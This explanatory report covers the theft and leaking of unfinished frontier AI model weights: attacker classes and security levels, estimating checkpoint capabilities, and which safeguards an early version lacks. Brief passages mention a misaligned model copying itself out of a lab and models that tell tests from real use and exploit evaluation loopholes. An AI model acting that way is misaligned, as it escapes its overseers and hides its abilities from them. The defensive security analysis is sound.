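# Theft and leaking of unfinished frontier AI models: what an early version could do, and how labs can protect it

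## Model weights, training stages and security levels

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. It consists of large files of numbers, which the company that makes it (the "lab") holds for months before any customer can use the model. During those months the lab saves copies, tests them, alters them and uses some of them in its own projects. Here, "early version" means any copy from before release, whether half-trained or ready to ship. Someone who obtains one can run it without the lab's knowledge or consent. Preventing this is largely ordinary computer security, but the asset is unusual because a few terabytes of data can hold the product of a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and the model may have dangerous abilities that the lab has not yet measured or trained it to withhold.

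### What the weights are

Most current models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of a connection between units. In security work, "weights" means all the numbers a model learns in training.

The weights of a language model start close to random. The training software feeds the network a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gave the true next token probability p, its error, or loss, is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. The software then calculates how the loss L would change with each weight w and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In its simplest form, the rule is w → w − η·∂L/∂w,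 where η is the size of the step. After trillions of tokens the network predicts well, and whatever it has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming is stored in the final values of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes.

The best-known case for making the weights the main thing to protect comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with more than thirty experts. It compares the cost of making a model with the cost of running one. Making a leading model takes computing power ("compute"), data and the know-how of many engineers, and the weights are the product of all three. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only computers and the architecture,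 meaning the layout of the network into which the numbers fit, to run the finished model. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are for models of 2023, and larger models need more hardware to run at all, but building a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

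Keeping the architecture secret also does little to stop a thief. The architecture is a small piece of information that many engineers need to know, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. The weights are easier to defend because they are bulky, a lab can keep them in a few places, and most staff who use a model never need to read its files.

A lab's training techniques are also secret, and may be more valuable than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. A stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen technique can't be run by itself but can be applied to every later model by a rival with enough chips and engineers. Techniques also leak more easily. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, puts the amount an attacker would need to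 remove in a month at a kilobyte for key secrets and roughly two terabytes for weights. So a lab that guards its weights perfectly could still lose its lead. Weights matter more for near-term misuse, because a thief can use them without a research programme.

Copying is also irreversible. The original stays in place, so the lab may not notice the theft. Unencrypted weights can't be revoked like a stolen password, because they run without contacting the lab and the holder can duplicate them at will. The lab's monitoring, account bans and later corrections work only on its own servers, so they don't affect a copy held elsewhere. Police might seize a disk, but nobody could show that it held the last copy. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, perhaps two, whose weights had permanently leaked. Newer models eventually outperform a stolen one, but this limits its commercial value more than the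 harm someone can do with it in the meantime.

### The stages of training and what each leaves behind

Bengio and colleagues divide development into data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, deployment and later updates, and note that these steps often overlap. A somewhat finer division is more useful for analyzing theft, because each stage leaves a different kind of file on the lab's disks.

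Pretraining comes first and usually uses the most compute. Over weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips train the model to predict text and other data. Components fail constantly in a system that large, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights from which the run can restart. A full checkpoint also stores the training algorithm's running records for each weight, which make it considerably larger than the weights alone and matter to anyone who wants to continue the training. The early versions from this stage are partly trained checkpoints, often a long series.

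Towards the end of pretraining, many labs use fewer ordinary web pages and more selected material, such as mathematics, code and scientific writing. They also reduce the learning rate towards zero. Names for this stage include "mid-training" and "annealing". Checkpoints saved before and after it can differ in ability by more than their dates suggest. The stage ends with the base model, which has broad knowledge and will continue any text it is given, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

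Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Bengio and colleagues report that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computation when the model is used. A thief who takes a base model therefore lacks much of what the finished model will be able to do, at least at first. Post-training also produces a series of instruction-following checkpoints, each usually more useful than the last.

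Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Labs often mix it in with the rest of post-training, so treating it as a separate stage is partly a simplification. The distinction matters because labs also keep a "helpful-only" version without safety training, alongside the safety-trained candidate for release. The helpful-only model follows instructions without refusing, and testers use it to find out what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it.

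During testing, the lab and sometimes outside evaluators examine one or more release candidates, and a candidate that fails goes back for more training. Around this time, engineers also build the surrounding product, including any filters that block harmful requests and answers. These filters are separate software, so someone who copies only the weights does not get them.

Labs may use a finished model internally, for their own research and programming, before releasing it or instead of releasing it. For the purposes of theft, such a model belongs with the early versions, and it may be the most valuable of them. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model that the public could not use solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. In November 2026 the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold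 models far more powerful than their public ones. The internal period can also last much longer than a lab planned. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays another Axios report that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, oversees unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

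The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from the labs. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), argues that as AI automates AI research, more of a frontier model's value comes from use inside the lab than from customers. States would then have strong reasons to steal a model that nobody outside the lab has used.

The early period ends when the lab releases the model, either by letting people use it over the internet while keeping the weights (a closed release) or by letting anyone download the weights (an open-weight release). After release, the lab still needs to guard a closed model, along with the base model, the helpful-only version and any old checkpoints it has not deleted.

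### Theft, leak, unauthorised use and distillation

News reports tend to use "stolen model" for very different events. These events differ in what leaves the lab, and therefore in what the lab can still do about it.

Theft means taking the weights without permission, by hacking, by physical access or through an insider. An intruder who uses an engineer's stolen credentials to copy a checkpoint out of storage commits theft. So does an employee who is allowed to work with the weights but smuggles out a copy for a rival.

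In a leak, the weights spread by mistake or through someone who had been given a copy. For example, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and the weights soon appeared online. Preventing leaks requires different measures from preventing theft, because a leak can happen without an intruder defeating the lab's own defences. Leaks and theft have much the same effect on the lab's control over the model afterwards.

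Unauthorised use of a running model does not give the user a copy of its weights. For example, an outsider might obtain a contractor's login and send questions to a model still under test. The outsider could keep the answers and perhaps do harm with them, but the lab can end the access by closing the account, read the logs and fix the security gap.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The practice is common and often legitimate. For example, the Chinese lab DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning from its own DeepSeek-R1. But a competitor can also distill another lab's model without permission, gaining some of its abilities without obtaining its weights. The student is usually an imperfect copy, but the lab cannot recall it, just as it cannot recall stolen weights. RAND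 lists distillation as a route of attack, separate from model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights themselves from the model's answers. An early version with no public interface offers few openings for either attack, as long as its outputs stay inside the lab. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list outputs among the assets to secure.

### Classes of attacker and levels of protection

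How well a lab protects its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The table gives the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them. The figures for people, money and time are rough upper limits for a single operation.

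| Class of attack | People | Budget | Duration | What the attackers start with | Matching level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | No infrastructure and no access to the lab | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
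| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Several months | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
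| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

The classes mark points on a continuum, and each includes the capacities of those below it. OC3 is unusual because it covers both a gang of ten professionals and a single disgruntled researcher. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. Thiergart and colleagues add a newer kind of insider, a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the lab.

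The budgets can mislead because they cover only the specific operation, not what the attacker has already built. A state with a stock of undisclosed software flaws gets far more for $10 million than a newcomer would. The budgets also describe a single attempt, while RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. RAND doesn't quantify "likely", but Dean defines each level as a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If twenty attempts were independent and each had the remaining 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because defenders and attackers both learn from them, but a lab that many states want to steal from needs a wider safety margin than the definitions suggest.

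Each of the five levels describes the kind of attacker a lab should be able to stop. For each level, RAND also listed the measures that experts considered the minimum for reaching it, but called these benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A lab could implement every measure and still be open to theft through one forgotten copy, or it could reach the same protection by other means. Developers also treat the levels as goals rather than checklists. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aligns its levels with RAND's goals and principles but explicitly excludes the specific measures. This lets the developer adapt its security sensibly, but makes its claim of alignment harder for outsiders to check.

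An SL rating is therefore a judgement, and it is less certain at the higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed widely on the highest levels. Some believed the SL3 benchmark would stop everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Press reports that place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 also rest on reviewers' judgements. One example is *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times.

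A security level also describes a particular system protecting a particular model. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public access over the internet, and installation on another organisation's machines. An early version is mostly kept in the first three, where researchers want frequent and flexible access. A lab can therefore protect its public service well while a checkpoint of its next model sits on a more open research cluster. According to RAND, the level a model needs depends on what it can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether something comparable is already available elsewhere.

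## Estimating what a partly trained model can do

A lab needs to know what someone else could do with a checkpoint, both when deciding how closely to guard it and after it has been stolen or leaked. The lab can predict the model's loss from how far the training run has gone, and it can test the checkpoint directly. Both methods tend to underestimate what someone could do with the checkpoint, because anyone who has it, along with some skill and money, can train it further.

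### Predicting loss part-way through a run

The usual starting point is a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the 70-billion-weight model that the team built to test its conclusions:

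L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, averaged over many tokens. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because even a perfect predictor can't guess every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. The team fitted the constants to its results: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

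For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. After half the tokens, only the data term differs. It is larger by a factor of 2^0.28, or 1.21, which makes it 0.198 and the loss about 1.97. After a tenth of the tokens, the loss would be about 2.08. By this estimate, the second half of the run lowers the loss by less than 0.04 and raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from 13.9 to 14.4 per cent.

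The constants are reported to more decimal places than their accuracy justifies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected constants give a loss of about 1.97 for the finished model and 2.00 at the halfway point. The formula's predictions also get worse as the gap in compute grows between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). A frontier lab would do better to fit the constants to its own recent models.

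An outsider who knows only how much compute a run used can still roughly estimate the model's size. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why the best ratio of tokens to weights barely changes with scale: the best numbers of each grow with compute at nearly the same rate. Besiroglu and colleagues put that ratio at around 20, so a run of 5.9 × 10^23 operations would imply about 70 billion weights. The estimate fails for labs that deliberately train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run.

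These figures are all too optimistic for a real checkpoint from the middle of a run, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to finished runs. In those runs, the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, reaching that level as the tokens ran out. Halfway through, the rate is still 55 per cent of the peak. Large steps speed up progress but keep the weights bouncing around good values, so some of the improvement arrives only when the steps shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore warn that the loss measured mid-run is higher than that of a model whose schedule was meant to end at that point. The real halfway checkpoint in the example would have a loss somewhat above 1.97. Its holder could recover part of the difference by training it briefly at a falling rate, so the formula is a better guide to what a competent holder could reach than to how the checkpoint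 performs before further training.

### What tests of real checkpoints show

Loss is also an imprecise measure of any one skill, because it averages over every token and most tokens don't involve that skill. Suppose that one token in a hundred is the deciding step of a calculation, and that the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5. Its chance of getting such a step right rises from 5 to 61 per cent, but the average loss falls by only 0.025, which is less than the difference between the halfway point and the end in the example above.

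The alternative is to test the checkpoint. Frontier labs do not publish such results for their unfinished models, but a few open projects release their checkpoints, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo series is among the most complete. *How2Everything* (2026) tested many of these checkpoints on How2Bench, its own benchmark built from how-to procedures on the web. Practical instructions are close to what worries people about misuse, so the results are more relevant here than scores on most school-style benchmarks. The table gives the scores of two OLMo 2 models, with one billion and seven billion weights.

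| Point in training | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining steps | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 2.61 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 4.74 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 7.10 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 7.66 |
| 60% | 1.51 | 8.39 |
| 80% | 1.49 | 8.84 |
| End of pretraining | 1.59 | 10.43 |
| After mid-training | 6.39 | 22.29 |
| After post-training | 5.96 | 27.36 |

The larger model had two thirds of its end-of-pretraining score after a fifth of the steps, so a thief who took it then would have had a more capable model than the share of training completed suggests. Size mattered more than progress through the run. OLMo 2's 32-billion-weight version scored 12.29 after 72,000 steps, about a tenth of its pretraining, which is higher than the 7B model's score at the end of pretraining. Frontier models are far larger still, so an early checkpoint of one may outperform many finished models that anyone can download,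 even though it is weak compared with the model it will become.

The biggest jump came in mid-training, the final phase on selected data, which more than doubled the 7B model's score. The institute's model card describes three mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens each, merged into one model, compared with about four trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. Some of the gain came from lowering the learning rate to zero during the same phase, an improvement that a mid-run checkpoint has not yet had. The selected data also included questions with answers and worked problems, which teach a model the form of a good reply as well as its content. A raw checkpoint may be capable of a task and still score near zero because it starts producing text like a web page.

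A thief with a file from before mid-training is not necessarily far behind, because mid-training takes little compute. The hard part is having good data and knowing how to mix it.

How far these curves apply to frontier models is uncertain, because most of the public evidence comes from small systems. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), for example, uses checkpoints of models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights to study the order in which skills emerge. Even the finished Olmo 3 Base 32B narrowly trails Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on one group of question-answering tests, according to its makers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025). A lab has much better evidence about its own models, since it can test every checkpoint it saves. Methods that need less computation are also appearing. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes a predictor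 of benchmark results for models still in training. On OLMo-3-Instruct, a predictor fitted at one checkpoint worked about as well on later checkpoints as on the original.

### What post-training adds, and its cost

The gain from post-training in the OLMo table is modest, and the 1B model does slightly worse after it. Recent post-training has had its largest effects in mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the answer, rather than in how-to instructions. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1.

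DeepSeek described the work in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The team began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, and set it problems with known answers. For each problem the model wrote a group of 16 solutions, and a program gave each solution a reward r, mostly for a correct final answer. The training then made each solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

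advantage = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

If four of the sixteen solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the four successful attempts. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

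This process first produced R1-Zero, which had no prior fine-tuning on human examples. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. The model also learned to write much longer solutions and to go back over its own work. R1's training also included some fine-tuning on examples, to make the reasoning readable, and further reinforcement learning.

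DeepSeek estimated that the reasoning stage took 147,000 hours of chip time, worth $294,000 at $2 an hour. Of that, $202,000 was for R1-Zero, $10,000 for making the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1. The total was about 5 per cent of its estimate for training the base model, V3, which was about $5.6 million on the same basis. Neither estimate includes salaries, failed experiments or the purchase of the chips. The reasoning stage's share of training is not fixed, and by mid-2025 xAI was describing the reinforcement learning behind its Grok 4 model as taking place "at pretraining scale".

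A thief can get much of the benefit of post-training for less than the lab spends, because fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions costs less than developing the same reasoning through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried both methods on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba. The model scored 47.0 per cent on the same AIME problems after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent when it was instead fine-tuned on solutions written by R1. Good reasoning data from strong open-weight models is now plentiful, so a stolen base model is probably closer to being a useful reasoning model than its lab's post-training budget would suggest, though whoever holds it still needs engineers experienced in this kind of work.

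### Whether the abilities are already in the base model

Researchers argued throughout 2025 about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or merely brings out those a base model already has. If it merely brings them out, a stolen base model has nearly all the abilities of the finished model, and its low scores in early tests are misleading. If it creates new ones, the lab loses much less from a theft before post-training.

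*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a base model with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but at large k the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The paper concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions already within reach, and that it often narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. It held that distillation was different because a student model could learn new patterns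 of reasoning from its teacher.

Replies criticized both the measure and the training. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given hundreds of attempts can easily get one right by luck. When they counted only correct answers reached by sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model at every k. In *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on a wide mix of tasks for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual. It solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve in any number of attempts.

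These results conflict less than their titles suggest. This kind of reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so it has to start with tasks the model can already do occasionally. Over a long run, though, each skill that becomes reliable can let the model occasionally solve harder problems, which training can then reward. Short runs would then look like eliciting existing abilities, and long runs more like learning new ones. Nobody has shown where frontier training falls between the two.

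How useful a stolen model is depends largely on whether the holder can recognise a good answer. If the task is to write a program that must pass a set of tests, or a proof that a computer can verify, the holder can generate hundreds of attempts and keep the one that works. An ability that shows up only at large k is then real, but using it takes more compute. For a laboratory procedure with no quick check, one good answer among 255 bad ones is of little use, so post-training that raises the success rate on the first attempt makes a much bigger difference.

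### Pretraining loss and ability in 2026

Evidence from frontier models was scarce until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other AI methods harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, and proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for labs. (The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity.) *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. This means that the probability given to the correct next token grew by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second.

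OpenAI measured these losses on held-out text from its own codebase. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the losses, around 0.9 for 2024 models, aren't comparable to the 1.94 in the Chinchilla example. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

Comparing models from the same company shows how much post-training can add to a base model of given quality. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI dated 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, gives the supporting figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have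 almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

The pattern is stronger over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On this reading, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. This is consistent with Pachocki's claim, because a method that draws on the base model's intelligence can still account for most of the visible gains. But it means that a checkpoint's loss alone is not enough to judge how useful the checkpoint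 is.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Its exact contribution is hard to determine because labs changed several things at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists heavier reinforcement learning, more computation for each answer and written reasoning among these changes, and does not try to separate their effects cleanly. It also found no acceleration on one measure, based on a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on. Post-training may therefore improve a stolen model greatly in the areas where the holder trains it but only a little elsewhere.

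A stolen base model could also become more valuable after the theft, as public post-training methods improve. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose bases had the same log-perplexity, newer releases gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate of the open-weight frontier as a whole. If the trend holds for a stolen frontier base, the same file could support a noticeably stronger model a year later. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, and some of the gain must reflect developers spending more on post-training as well as doing it better.

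It is less clear what the steep fall in loss since February means. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once, which would make the drop a one-time catch-up. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Newer models may also train on more code. Ivanov found that the choice between code, web text and other data made little difference in the open-weight sample, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models. Whatever the cause, successive base models now differ by more than they did in 2024. A half-trained successor is therefore more likely than before to be better than the released model, so a lab can't assume that an unfinished model is worth less to a thief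 than the released one.

This suggests that a lab can still use loss to estimate what a checkpoint could become. It can train the checkpoint briefly at a falling learning rate, measure its loss, and look for earlier models of its own whose bases had a similar loss. It should then compare the checkpoint with the strongest model anyone made from such a base, rather than the first. For a checkpoint that matches GPT-4o's loss, the estimate is 127 by comparison with GPT-4o and 149 by comparison with o3. The higher figure is the safer estimate of what a capable holder could eventually get out of it.

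### What a holder has at each stage

The table applies to a holder who already has the computers and software to run the model. "Harness" means the program that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps.

| Early version | What it can do at once | What the holder would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the first tenth of pretraining | Continue text fluently and recall common facts; a very large model may already match smaller finished ones | Most of the pretraining, at most of its cost, then everything below |
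| Checkpoint from the middle or end of pretraining | Draw on most of the base model's broad knowledge, unreliably and with careful prompting | Any remaining pretraining, a short phase on selected data at a falling learning rate, then post-training |
| Base model after mid-training | Write code, solve some problems and answer questions framed as documents; succeed at harder tasks over many attempts | Instruction training, and reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on another model's reasoning |
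| Instruction-following checkpoint | Answer questions and carry out short tasks | More reinforcement learning for long or difficult work, and a harness |
| Helpful-only model | Nearly everything the finished model can do, without refusing | A harness for tasks that need tools |
| Release candidate or model in internal use | Everything the finished model can do, apart from requests it declines | A harness, and further training if the holder wants to remove the refusals |

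## Finding what safeguards an early version lacks

A stolen model may refuse harmful requests that it is able to fulfill, or it may lack the relevant knowledge because the lab kept it out. A lab can place safeguards in the training data, in the later stages of training, or in the software around the model, and how much protection a thief encounters depends on which of these it used. OpenAI was using all three by 2023, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (a system card is a lab's report on a model's abilities and risks). The company removed some unwanted material from the pretraining data, fine-tuned the model to refuse certain requests, and added classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to help monitor its service. A thief who had copied GPT-4 during pretraining would have received only the benefit of the cleaner data.

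### Filters, bans and monitoring

An input filter checks each request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The lab can also monitor many conversations for patterns of misuse and ban users who persist. All of these safeguards stay on the lab's servers when someone copies the weights. A thief could steal the filters as well but would have no reason to use them.

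Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has an extra outer layer of safeguards that blocks work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Someone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

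These safeguards can still help against an intruder who has only a login to a running early version, provided the lab has turned them on for its own staff. But engineers tend to build them late, around the release candidate, and testers often need them off. A lab could put filters and logging on its internal service as soon as it has a model that follows instructions, and exempt named testers.

Some models are never prepared for public release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Anthropic covered Model 2 in its risk report, but a model kept for internal use may still have fewer filters, because a coming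 release gives a lab its strongest reason to build them.

### Refusals and character training

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, so a thief gets it too, but only if the lab has already trained it in. The same is true of the steady dispositions, such as honesty and care, that character training aims to give a model.

OpenAI's 2023 comparison of an early version of GPT-4 with the launch version is old but unusually clear. "GPT-4-early" was fine-tuned to follow instructions and had minimal safety measures. "GPT-4-launch" had further training to make it helpful and harmless. GPT-4 finished its main training in August 2022 and OpenAI released it in March 2023, so the company held a capable model for about seven months while safety work was under way.

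The system card shows how both versions responded to seven requests for harmful content, on subjects such as money laundering and unlicensed guns. The early version complied with all seven. The launch version refused six but wrote a hostile sentence in response to the other, which asked for antisemitic wording that would escape moderation. OpenAI picked the examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often either version complied. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a rate for the released GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5, the previous model, rather than with the early version. The released GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5.

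The early version refused some requests, but not always the right ones. The technical report shows it declining to say where to buy cheap cigarettes, a legal request that the later version answered. A lab therefore can't assume that a checkpoint is protected just because it refuses some requests.

The knowledge needed to comply came mostly from pretraining. GPT-4's base model did as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions as the version trained with reinforcement learning. But the base model was awkward to use, and OpenAI's expert testers struggled to get the behaviour they were looking for, so the company compared two instruction-following versions instead. GPT-4-early would have been the most useful version to an unskilled thief, because it followed instructions readily and had little training in when to refuse.

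OpenAI also built automatic tests that estimated how likely a model was to produce hate speech, self-harm advice or illicit advice, partly to compare checkpoints during training. A lab that runs such tests on every instruction-following checkpoint can see roughly when the model starts refusing harmful requests, and which stored files date from before then.

### Measuring dangerous ability with helpful-only models

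Refusal tests show how a model responds to a request, but not what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous task 95 per cent of the time, but would succeed in 60 per cent of genuine attempts. A tester who asks it to do the task would see success in 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 per cent, of cases. The better the safety training works, the more this test understates what a thief could do with the model.

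Labs work around this by testing a helpful-only version. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 was one of these models. For its system card, Anthropic tested several snapshots from training, some of them helpful-only.

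The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives both kinds of result for harmful influence campaigns, which are organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. The fully trained model refused to run one, which protects the public from misuse of Anthropic's own service. The helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run one autonomously. This second result is reassuring about theft in this case, because it is the one that applies to a stolen copy.

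A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence than a high one, because a thief may train the model further. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. System cards mostly describe models that are about to be released. A lab that waits until a release is near to make a helpful-only version will have spent months guarding checkpoints whose dangerous abilities it had only estimated.

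Helpful-only models are also among the most dangerous files a lab owns. For someone planning misuse, one is more useful than the release candidate because it needs no alteration. The lab still has to make one, because otherwise it wouldn't know what any of its other versions could do. But it can guard the helpful-only model at least as closely as the finished one.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

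A lab can also try to prevent a model from learning something in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all the text, and removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons before training the others.

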